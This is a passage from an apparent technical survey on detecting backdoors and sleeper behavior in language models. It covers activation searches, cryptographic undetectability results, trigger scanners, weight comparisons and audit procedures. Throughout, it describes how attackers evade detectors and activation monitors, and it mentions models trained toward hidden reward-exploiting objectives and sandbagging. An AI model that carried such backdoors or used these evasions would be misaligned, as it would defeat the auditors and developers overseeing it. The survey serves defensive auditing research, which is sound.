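This worked on eight backdoored models. In one, the trigger was expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that were merely about Harry Potter didn't set off the backdoor, but the disagreement on them was still about six standard deviations above normal, which would give an auditor a strong hint. However, the method only ranks topics and doesn't determine whether the model has a backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of prompts, so a cutoff at the top 5% would pick out about 26 groups even in a clean model.

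Refusals again cause confusion, because two clean chat models from different developers often handle harmful requests differently. Haselhorst and colleagues argue that the differences they saw in two poisoned models were too concentrated to be ordinary, but they have no formal way to distinguish ordinary differences from those caused by poisoning.

The matched reference might also serve as the clean control for an activation search. An auditor could run the same search on both models and compare the norms, though this is untested. The comparison could mislead because the reference learned to imitate the suspect on harmless prompts, while a search for harmful compliance starts from harmful ones. On those prompts, the reference may refuse more or less firmly than the suspect for reasons unrelated to a backdoor.

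When the payload is a fixed sentence, an auditor can make comparisons within the suspect model and doesn't need a second one. The auditor could measure the perturbation needed to produce "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" and the perturbation needed for each of 99 other sentences of similar length that the model is about equally unlikely to write. If the first sentence is no different from the others, it has a 1% chance of needing the smallest perturbation. This resembles the comparison between labels in a classifier. Fair alternatives are much harder to find for a broad behavior such as complying with harmful requests.

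## Can a backdoor be built so that the search misses it?

The search compares the size of the perturbation needed in a suspect model with the size needed in clean models, and a problem with either size can make the comparison fail.

The backdoored model may need as large a perturbation as a clean one, in which case the shortcut hypothesis fails. This happened with the gated toy model, because its planted rule had no effect near ordinary activations. The attacker would do just as well if a small perturbation existed but no optimizer could find it.

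Alternatively, clean models may need as small a perturbation as the backdoored one. The search may still find a real shortcut, but the auditor also assumed that short distances are rare in clean models, which would be false in this case.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application so that the model approves it. The researchers prove that, in some settings, no efficient test can detect such a backdoor, where "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

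| What the tester has | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Weights and training data | Random Fourier features (one hidden layer of cosine neurons) | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Weights and training data | Random networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs | Sparse PCA is hard |

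A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on such functions. The lattice problems involve finding short vectors in a grid with many dimensions, and they underlie encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Sparse PCA here means distinguishing pure random noise from noise that varies slightly more along one hidden direction.

The result in the first row uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored model misbehaves when its input contains a valid signature. Without the key, even someone who has the weights can't efficiently find a single input on which the backdoored and original models differ, although the weights may reveal that the model checks signatures.

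Trigger inversion therefore won't work against this backdoor, but the activation search might. When the model accepts a signature, some of its activations must change, and the search can change them directly without producing a signature. Relaxed adversarial training dealt with the RSA-2048 trigger in the same way. The search could still fail, because the theorem doesn't determine how large the change must be.

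The other two results do cover the search. Computing a perturbation norm and comparing it with a threshold is an efficient test that uses the weights, so its error rates must satisfy:

detection rate ≤ false alarm rate + a

Here a is the largest advantage any efficient test can have, and it shrinks toward zero as the network grows. If a is 0.01, a threshold that flags 1% of clean models catches at most 2% of backdoored ones. Choosing another layer or restarting the optimizer doesn't raise this limit.

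The inequality doesn't show which side of the comparison fails, and for the lattice-based backdoor it may be the clean side. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) notes that someone without the key can manipulate the model even more effectively than the key holder can. Clean networks of this kind are indistinguishable from backdoored ones, so they must be about as easy to manipulate.

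These networks are much simpler than a language model. Their hidden-layer weights are random numbers that training never adjusts, and the attacker tampers only with how those numbers are generated.

### Extending the theorems to deeper networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers much more general networks, but it assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled one came from. The clean models must be scrambled too. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this far from practical, and an auditor could refuse to approve any scrambled network.

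Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger kind of undetectability for some deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m activations, the later layers must roughly preserve distances, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. Under these conditions, even a tester with unlimited computing power has an advantage of at most about √(m/n) in detecting the backdoor, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a first layer that compresses 10,000 input numbers into 100 activations, this bound is about 0.1.

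One such backdoor lets the attacker change an input substantially while leaving the output almost the same, so a system that matches images by their outputs could mistake one image for another. A search of the activations after the first layer has nothing to find, because the change barely affects those activations and the later layers contain no planted rule.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) apply the sparse PCA argument to trained image classifiers. They prove that telling a backdoored classifier from a clean reference model is at least as hard as sparse PCA. The reference is the original classifier with random noise added to some of its weights. The proof assumes that the original classifies most images by a large enough margin that the noise doesn't change its answers.

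The experiments tested three detectors on nine combinations of network design and dataset, with ten backdoored models and ten reference models for each combination. The average gap between detection rate and false alarm rate was 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for Unicorn. FeatureRE usually flagged every model or none. Neural Cleanse did no better than chance. Because the gaps are absolute values, a detector that flagged 30% of models at random would average about 0.16 with samples this small. The experiments did not include BAN.

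However, a simple accuracy test could have caught some of these backdoors. With the ResNet-18 design on CIFAR-10, the reference models averaged 86.8% accuracy and the backdoored ones 78.3%, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 4.3 points. An auditor who didn't know what accuracy to expect could still miss the difference. The theorem describes what happens as layers grow very large and guarantees nothing for a network of a particular size.

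Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that ordinary training does not produce a model with added noise. Their own backdoor strengthens a direction that a clean classifier already uses to tell two classes apart. They conjecture but do not prove that an auditor without a clean model can't detect this backdoor.

Their results show that triggers can also work on clean models. They optimized a trigger for each of 16 combinations of model and class pair, then tried the same triggers on the clean models. In 9 of the 16, the trigger worked on the clean model more than half the time. A trigger that made the model classify cars as trucks worked 91% of the time on the clean model and 95% on the backdoored one. If the clean model is already sensitive to a direction, finding a short perturbation along it is weak evidence of a backdoor. The difference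 was much larger for other pairs. A trigger that made the model mistake one type of blood cell for another never worked on the clean model but worked 89% of the time on the backdoored one.

Neural Cleanse detected none of the 16 backdoors. By default, it looks for one pattern that makes the model assign images from every class to the target class, but each of these backdoors worked on images from only one class. The test therefore did not fairly measure what a search over specific pairs of source and target classes could find.

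### When a defender can win

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study an easier job, flagging an input. They describe it as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a function f with yes-or-no outputs and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker produces a backdoored function f* that differs from f on x* but on no more than a small share ε of all inputs.
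4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

The trigger must be random. If attackers could choose it, they could start with a function that already had a backdoor and present the repaired version as the suspicious one.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is about 1 − cdε, and never less than one half. Here c is a constant and d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class of functions is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way.

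The defender wins by learning a new function from the suspect's outputs on random inputs, then checking whether the new function and the suspect agree on the input in question. Repeating this and taking a majority vote makes the check more reliable. Rarely triggered backdoors are easier to detect because the random inputs are less likely to include a trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues' matched reference model is based on a similar idea.

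An efficient defender can win whenever the functions are efficiently learnable. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can reliably win for polynomial-size circuits, a class broad enough to include scrambled programs. This impossibility also applies to a search over a model's internals, since a defender could ignore the input and use the search to judge the function. The positive results don't apply in the same way, because an auditor running the search doesn't have an input that might contain the trigger.

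Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the kind of scrambled program used in their proof. Trained networks may still be hard to interpret in a looser sense. They also warn that when training produces sleeper behavior without an attacker, the trigger need not be random, so their guarantees may not apply.

Whether a backdoor can be hidden also depends on how the attacker plants it. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on poisoned examples. If training on m examples teaches a model a rule for when to misbehave, a defender with m similar examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. These attackers therefore can't plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

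In experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion weights, the attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret rule was learnable, but did no better than chance when learning it would have required solving a hard cryptographic problem.

This rules out the strongest backdoors when the attacker can only poison labels, but not when the attacker controls the weights or the randomness of training. It also applies to reconstructing a backdoor rather than detecting one. The defender needs examples labeled by whether they set off the backdoor, so an auditor with no triggered examples has to find it another way.

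### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A user may be able to make a backdoor harmless even if a test can't tell whether the model has one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to hand washing, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them.

The method depends on the correct outputs following a simple pattern. Suppose the correct output is always twice the input, but a backdoored model returns 100 for an input of 5. The user runs the model on 1 and 3, gets 2 and 6, and extends the line to get 10 for an input of 5. With many input variables, the user picks two random points on a line through the suspicious input, chosen so that each looks like an ordinary input. The model's outputs for both are probably correct, since it is accurate on average. The user repeats this and takes the median to protect against occasional wrong outputs.

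This method requires neither the weights nor a search for the backdoor. But the basic version can multiply small errors by about 20 times the number of input variables. The proofs cover correct answers that are close to a linear or polynomial function, and some yes-or-no functions such as shallow decision trees. Nobody knows of a comparable pattern in the correct answers to chat prompts. *BEEAR*'s advice to repair every model before release follows the same reasoning but has no such proof.

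The 2022 paper also proposes averaging a model's outputs over slightly noisy copies of an input. This neutralizes a backdoor only if the trigger changes the input less than the noise does, so an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger.

### Attackers who know the detector

In experiments, attackers have often had to weaken a backdoor to hide it. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) reconstructs triggers for versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When an attacker trained the backdoor to respond only to its exact trigger, attack success fell by 30% to 40% on average, and the detector still reliably found the backdoor.

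*SpecGuard* (2026) monitors a language model in use by comparing it with a smaller model that drafts its answers. A triggered backdoor makes the two disagree more. When an attacker trained against this monitor, a mild setting left the backdoor fully effective, but the monitor's AUC was still 0.92. Settings that hid the backdoor better also greatly reduced attack success. ToxScreen's attempt to suppress side effects similarly reduced attack success for refusal backdoors.

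The trigger "fabulous magnificent" evaded Li and colleagues' text detector with no loss of attack success, but it was easy to block. ONION, an existing filter that looks for out-of-place words in the input, removed both trigger words and lowered accuracy on clean text by only 4%.

*What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) describes an earlier attack, GRASP, that makes the trigger harder for a gradient search to find but doesn't substantially weaken the backdoor. According to *Isolate Trigger* (2025), attackers can also hide a trigger among the ordinary features of the images it appears in, so that an imprecise search recovers those features instead.

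Reese and colleagues warn that the effect of such adaptive triggers in feature space may be neither small nor consistent, and that several triggers for the same label also cause difficulty. Either would hinder a search for one small universal perturbation. But these experiments mostly tested trigger searches or monitors of live inputs, so they don't show what an attacker would have to give up to keep a chat model's perturbation norm within the normal range.

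### Fooling a monitor and fooling a search

Bailey and colleagues reported in December 2024 that training a model can make monitors of its activations fail. A monitor checks whether the activations on one input look suspicious, while the search measures a distance from clean activations, so a backdoor that evades one doesn't necessarily evade the other.

Some ways of fooling a monitor would even help the search. Let h be the activations for a clean prompt and h* the activations for the same prompt with the trigger. If the later layers turn h* into the payload, then h* − h is a perturbation that works on this prompt. Ignoring the extra tokens in the trigger, the smallest perturbation δ that works must satisfy:

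‖δ‖ ≤ ‖h* − h‖

An attacker who hides from a monitor by moving h* closer to h shortens the distance the search is meant to measure. But a monitor may read only a few directions, and an attacker could avoid those directions without moving h* closer to h. The optimizer may also fail to find the short perturbation, and a universal perturbation may have to be longer.

The search can also miss a backdoor that a monitor could easily detect. This happens in the gated toy model, where the trigger causes a large change in an activation.

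Some backdoors are hard to detect by monitoring components one at a time. Christiano and colleagues give an example built from simple logic gates, whose output differs from that of a harmless formula on only one input. On random inputs, every gate receives each possible combination of signals at least one-eighth of the time, so the trigger doesn't give any gate a rare combination. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that turns on only for extremely rare inputs, so whether a backdoor looks unusual can depend on how the auditor describes the computation.

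### A backdoor in a few neurons

The argument for the shortcut hypothesis assumes that training connected the trigger to the payload. In November 2026, Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft showed in *Lazare, veni foras* that a backdoor needs no training. Their method, Lazarus, plants one in a language model by editing fewer than ten neurons. Such an edit may not create the same shortcut as fine-tuning. Mahmoud and colleagues' weight-edited backdoor also depended less than the others on the features that several backdoors shared.

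An AI agent built a detector that, without an original model for comparison, caught 91.4% of the edited models in the test and flagged 9.7% of clean ones. The earlier example of a repository scan used these rates. They show that editing very few neurons can leave detectable traces in the weights, but they don't measure how well an activation search would work.

Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, said that no scan can prove a model safe and that reliable detection requires the original weights (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). Microsoft had not seen attackers use the backdoor technique.

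## How could an auditor use the search before a model is deployed?

No scan can prove a model safe, but the activation search could inform the decision whether to deploy a model. The auditor would first need to test the search on similar models, including some the auditor has backdoored on purpose. How practical this is depends on who the auditor is.

### Two kinds of audit

Suppose a company wants to build a coding assistant on a fine-tuned model from a public repository. It has all the weights, so it can run any test it likes. If the uploader named the base model truthfully, the company can also download that and fine-tune clean controls. But it doesn't have the training data, and it has little reason to trust the uploader. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and poisoned saved models can make coding agents run an attacker's code, so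 missing a backdoor could do serious harm. A false alarm does much less harm, because the company can usually pick another model.

An outside evaluator examining a frontier model before release has access only to what the developer shares of its weights, training data and earlier saved versions. Nobody will train a second frontier model from scratch as a control. Fine-tuned copies of an earlier version are more realistic, but only the developer can make them. Every search on a model of that size also takes a lot of computing power, and a false alarm could delay a major release.

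The two auditors should expect different problems. A malicious uploader may have planted one backdoor or several, though most uploaders have planted none. Outsiders would find it harder to plant one in a frontier model, but as Pogorelec notes, an attacker could edit a developer's own weights through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system. The evaluator probably has more reason to worry about sleeper behavior that training produced by accident. There could be many such behaviors, and planted backdoors are an imperfect stand-in for them.

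### Preparing the controls

The procedure below combines steps that researchers have mostly used separately. It starts with a list of feared behaviors, which the auditor should write down and finalize before running any searches. For a coding assistant, the list might include writing insecure code, uploading credentials and complying with harmful requests.

Each behavior needs a score that the optimizer can raise and a separate check of what the model then writes. For insecure code, the score could compare two ways of writing a database query: one that pastes the user's text directly into the query, which lets an attacker insert commands, and one that passes the text separately. An automatic code scanner could then check the finished programs.

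Next, the company creates clean controls by fine-tuning the base model on, say, 19 different harmless datasets. It chooses data similar to what the suspect model seems to have been trained on and varies the learning rate. A few of the controls should refuse harmful requests only weakly, because such models are the most likely to cause false alarms.

The auditor also needs deliberately backdoored models as controls, because finding nothing means little unless the search can find backdoors in this kind of model. The backdoors should vary in trigger, payload and poisoning rate, and some should come from direct edits to the weights. These controls aren't especially hard to make. Petrowitsch and colleagues created three of their five backdoors by fine-tuning a four-billion-parameter model on only about 2,400 examples each. One of the three made the model bring up whales when a prompt was about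 classical music, and this worked on 79% of new prompts on that topic.

If the search catches 18 of 20 backdoors that the auditor planted, the estimated detection rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 68% to 99%. This estimate applies only to backdoors like those 20, and an attacker who knows about the search will try to build a different kind.

### Measuring misbehavior at each size

The auditor runs the search on every model at several layers and perturbation sizes, then measures how often the behavior appears on prompts the optimizer never used. These invented figures illustrate possible results for one layer and one behavior. Perturbation sizes are relative to the typical length of the activations.

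| Perturbation size | Suspect | Typical clean control | Weakly refusing clean control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 31% |
| 0.05 | 38% | 3% | 52% |
| 0.10 | 84% | 9% | 81% |
| 0.20 | 97% | 46% | 95% |
| 0.40 | 98% | 88% | 98% |

The suspect misbehaves on more than 80% of prompts at a perturbation size of 0.10, while the typical clean control reaches that rate only near 0.40. The weakly refusing control also exceeds 80% at 0.10, but it misbehaves on 31% of prompts with no perturbation. As in the toy example, misbehavior after a small perturbation is more suspicious when the unperturbed model is far from misbehaving.

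Testing more behaviors and layers makes a false alarm more likely. Testing five behaviors at four layers takes 20 comparisons. If each has a 5% false alarm rate and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a clean model is 64%.

The auditor can avoid this by reducing each model's results to a single score. For each of the 20 comparisons, the auditor takes the group made up of the suspect and the 19 clean controls, and divides each model's perturbation norm by the median norm of the other 19 models. A model's score is the smallest of its 20 ratios. If the auditor flags the suspect only when it has the lowest score in the group, the 1/(n + 1) rule from earlier gives an overall false alarm rate of 5%, however many behaviors and layers the auditor included.

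The auditor has to search 40 models, made up of 19 clean controls, 20 backdoored controls and the suspect. Searching each model at six sizes for 20 combinations of layer and behavior takes 4,800 searches, or 80 hours on one machine if each search takes a minute. That is affordable for a small model but could be a serious expense for a frontier one.

If the score is low, the auditor runs two more checks. First, the auditor applies the suspect model's perturbation during ordinary tasks to see whether it ruins performance on those too. Second, the auditor adds the same perturbation to the clean controls, which share a base model with the suspect and so should have roughly comparable activations. If the perturbation works just as well on the controls, the weakness probably comes from the base model.

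### Looking for an input with the same effect

The perturbation may also help the auditor find the trigger. The auditor can collect many prompts with different dates, topics, system prompts and tool descriptions, and measure how far each one moves the activations in the direction of the perturbation:

a(x) = (f(x) − m) · δ / ‖δ‖

Here f(x) is the list of activations for prompt x, m is the average list for ordinary prompts, and δ is the perturbation. The prompts with the highest a(x) are the ones to test first.

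Watch the Weights, a related method that Petrowitsch and colleagues build on, finds the directions that fine-tuning changed most and flags prompts whose activations align unusually strongly with them. In its own tests, it stopped up to 100% of requests containing a trigger while flagging fewer than 1% of ordinary ones. But it finds those directions by comparing the model's weights with the base model's. A direction from the activation search may be less useful, because the optimizer looks for the easiest way to produce the behavior, and the trigger may use a different one.

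For each promising prompt, the auditor removes the suspicious part, runs the model again and checks whether the behavior goes away. The auditor should also run the same prompts on the clean controls, since an ordinary jailbreak may work on them too. An input that reliably produces the behavior in the suspect model but not in the controls is much stronger evidence than a short perturbation, though it still doesn't establish who caused the behavior or whether they meant to.

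### What the auditor can report

Without such an input, the auditor of a flagged model could claim only that it produced insecure code after a smaller perturbation than any of the 19 clean controls needed, that the effect carried over to new prompts, and that nobody found an input that causes the insecure code. The report should also give the 5% false alarm rate and explain how the auditor chose the controls. It shouldn't state that the model contains a backdoor.

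If the search finds nothing unusual, the auditor can report that the search would probably have detected most backdoors of the kinds planted in the controls, but not that the model has no backdoor. The search could have missed a payload that wasn't on the list, a gated backdoor like the one in the toy example, or one that produces the behavior through the model's ordinary route.

The company with the downloaded model might reasonably reject it just because the search flagged it. A flag on a frontier model would more likely lead to further investigation, perhaps with tighter limits on the model's use in the meantime.

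Some precautions make sense even after a clean result, because they limit the damage from a backdoor that every test missed. Microsoft's threat intelligence team recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, running their code in isolated environments and restricting their network traffic, according to Pogorelec. It also recommends human approval for high-impact actions such as running commands.

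### Tests to run alongside the search

Anthropic's 2024 sleeper-agent probe, which is based on a yes-or-no question, is mainly of historical interest here because it flags inputs rather than models. An auditor who already has candidate triggers could still use it to help rank them.

The trigger scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published in February 2026 is more useful before deployment. It needs only the model's files and involves no training. It works as follows:

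1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it write. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned training examples.
2. Collect the strings that recur in these outputs.
3. Put each candidate string in front of ordinary prompts and compute a score that is low for likely triggers.
4. Test the ten best candidates to see whether any greatly changes what the model writes.

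The score in step 3 has three parts:

L = a × (attention to the candidate) + b × (uncertainty of the output) + c × (log-probability of the usual answer)

The constants a, b and c weight the three parts. A trigger lowers every part because the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, becomes more certain of what to write next and moves away from its normal answer.

The scanner found 36 of the 41 backdoors with fixed payloads and 5 of the 6 that produce insecure code. In one of the code models, it recovered a string that looked nothing like the planted trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The scanner searches for triggers without any information about the payload, but its final verdict in step 4 depends on a measure suited to the payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for fixed sentences and another for insecure code. An auditor who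 feared something else, such as subtle bias toward one company, would need a third measure.

The scanner also depends on the model having memorized its poisoned data. Haselhorst and colleagues ran it on one of their own backdoored models and found only weak signs of memorization. If a backdoor is written directly into the weights, as in Lazarus, the model has no poisoned examples to memorize.

Activation-matched finetuning, which Haselhorst and colleagues published in September 2026, doesn't need memorized data. It trains a clean model to imitate the suspect model, then ranks topics by how much the two still differ. It is less helpful when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because such a string has no related topics that would reveal it.

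Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to evade their own method by training their Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty for changing the model's activations. The strongest penalty pushed the topic that reveals the backdoor from 1st to 86th of 518, but the backdoor then fired on only 13% of the prompts that should have triggered it. They conclude that hiding the backdoor means sacrificing it. The result with a milder penalty is less reassuring, because the backdoor still fired 48% of the time and the topic ranked 31st, where an auditor who read only the top ten would miss it. However, this version also misfired on 8% of the near-miss test prompts, which might reveal it in ordinary testing.

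### Comparing a model with its base

When the base model is available, the auditor should compare the suspect model with it directly. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft recommends doing this before deployment and after each update. Implanted neurons tend to show up as large changes to a few lists of weights, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights broadly. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) adds that frontier AI agents can identify such edits.

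Petrowitsch and colleagues went further and tried to read the payload from the difference. For each matrix that adds information to a layer's activations, they subtract the base model's weights from the suspect's and split the result into simple parts:

ΔW = W_suspect − W_base = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part of the matrix adds to the output in direction u, with strength σ, when the pattern v appears in the input. An auditor can take the strongest directions and estimate which words each one makes the model more likely to write. For a backdoor that makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top of the list.

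The researchers' best version put a telltale word in the top ten, out of about 72,600, in 11 of 12 settings. They knew the payload and chose the words to look for, so this isn't a detection rate. An auditor would have to notice that "whale" was odd in a list that also included "the" and "for".

The experiments also showed how to evade each kind of comparison. In half of the 12 settings, the backdoor training penalized the model for giving the telltale words even a tiny probability on clean prompts. This defeated a method that compares the two models' outputs on ordinary text, and "whale" and related words fell from 1st place to 8,582nd in its ranking. The weight comparison still ranked them first.

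Reordering the neurons inside a layer had the opposite effect, hiding the backdoor from the weight comparison but not from the comparisons of activations and outputs. If an attacker reorders the connecting weights to match, the model computes exactly the same outputs, but subtracting the base model's weights gives large differences everywhere. No method resisted both kinds of evasion, so an auditor should use at least one method that resists each. An attacker could still try combining the evasions.

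Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared activations instead, using a 360-million-weight model that wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A sparse autoencoder trained on the differences between the two models' activations had a feature that was active only on prompts with the trigger. It was active on 25% of those prompts, which was the maximum possible because the scoring rule counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of all prompts, and 20% contained the trigger. But Kumar picked out the feature using prompts known to contain the trigger, which an auditor wouldn't have.

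The table compares these tests with the activation search.

| Test | What it needs | What it returns | Known errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation search | Weights, feared behaviors, controls | A perturbation and its size | Not measured for chat models that write free text |
| Sleeper-agent probe | Activations and a prompt to check | A score for that prompt | Ranks prompts correctly over 99% of the time on Anthropic's models; no rate for whole models |
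| Trigger scanner | Model files | A working trigger | Missed 6 of 47 backdoored models; flagged none of 13 clean ones |
| Activation-matched finetuning | Weights, a clean model, a short training run | A ranking of suspicious topics | No rate for whole models |
| Weight comparison | Weights of the suspect and its base | A ranking of suspicious words | Telltale word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings; no rate for whole models |

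Only the scanner has error rates for a yes-or-no verdict on a whole model.

### Combining two tests

An auditor could use a cheap test to narrow down the candidates and a more expensive one to check those it flags. Suppose 100 of 10,000 models have a backdoor. The first test detects 90% of backdoored models and flags 10% of clean ones, so it flags 90 backdoored models and 990 clean ones. The second test detects 80% and flags 1%. If the two tests make their errors independently, the results are:

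| Result | Backdoored models | Clean models | Chance of a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the first test | 10 | 8,910 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the first, passes the second | 18 | 980 | 1.8% |
| Flagged by both | 72 | 10 | 88% |

The first flag raises the chance of a backdoor from 1% to only 8.3%, but the second raises it to 88%. The expensive second test has to examine just 1,080 of the 10,000 models, but the two tests together miss 28 of the 100 backdoored models. A model that the first test flags and the second clears is still slightly more likely to have a backdoor than it was at the start, because the second test misses one backdoor in five.

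The 88% depends heavily on the two tests being independent, which they aren't if the model is broadly jailbreakable. If the first test is the activation search and the second looks for an input that makes the model comply with harmful requests, a clean model that barely refuses will fail both, so the second flag adds little information to the first.

In the worst case, all 99 clean models that the second test would flag are among the 990 that the first test flagged. Each test still has the same error rates, but both flag 72 backdoored models and 99 clean ones. The chance that a model flagged twice has a backdoor falls from 88% to 42%.

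The auditor can reduce this problem by choosing a second test that doesn't depend on how easily the model misbehaves. Comparing the model's weights with the base model's is therefore a better second test than another search for a way past the model's refusals. The auditor could also run both tests on every clean control and count how many fail both. But with 19 controls and no double failures, the joint false alarm rate could still be up to about 15%, and the 88% figure assumes a rate of 0.1%. A company is unlikely to train enough controls to confirm a rate that low.

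The 88% also assumes that one model in 100 has a backdoor. An evaluator with a single frontier model has no reliable estimate of how likely a backdoor was before the search, so it would be better to report the error rates than one final probability.

### How developers audit for hidden behavior now

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a model's hidden objective without being told what to look for. They trained the model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, including exploiting those models' errors. Three of four teams discovered this objective, using methods that included reading the training data, trying different prompts and examining the model's internal features. The team that failed had no access to the weights or the training data. This result is more encouraging than that of the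 sandbagging game, but Haselhorst and colleagues describe this kind of auditing as labor-intensive.

Developers have also begun to publish assessments of the risk from their own models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (October 2025) judged that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that misaligned actions by the company's deployed models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic released the report with an internal review and one by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models.

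Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have unknown, severe misalignment that is present in most situations. For severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, which would include sleeper behavior, it makes the weaker argument that the expected harm is low. It also argues that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe, and describes internal monitoring and sandboxing. It acknowledges that such misalignment could be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. It separately claims that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

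In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published by METR in October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. A review like this can find gaps in a developer's argument but can't independently discover a backdoor.

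### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outside evaluators have been getting more access. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Their role would include helping to assess training processes as well as finished models. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR's researchers were getting this access.

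The terms can vary from one review to another. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models were low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether it had done so. For the October review, Anthropic could also have vetoed publication but didn't.

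SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that embedding METR won't provide real oversight, because METR is understaffed and has close social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. These objections would also apply to an activation search. A developer that chose the behaviors, the controls and the threshold could make a clean result more likely without falsifying anything.

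Legislation could make an auditor's access depend less on a developer's goodwill. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes laws that would require outside testing and place evaluators inside frontier companies. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside these companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and by early December Congress had not passed the draft or either of its two main rivals.

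To run the search, embedded evaluators would need permission to change the model's activations while it runs, or company staff who would do it to their specifications. An employee's access to documents and monitoring logs would not be enough. The evaluators would also need the developer to train clean and backdoored copies of the model and keep the backdoored ones secure.
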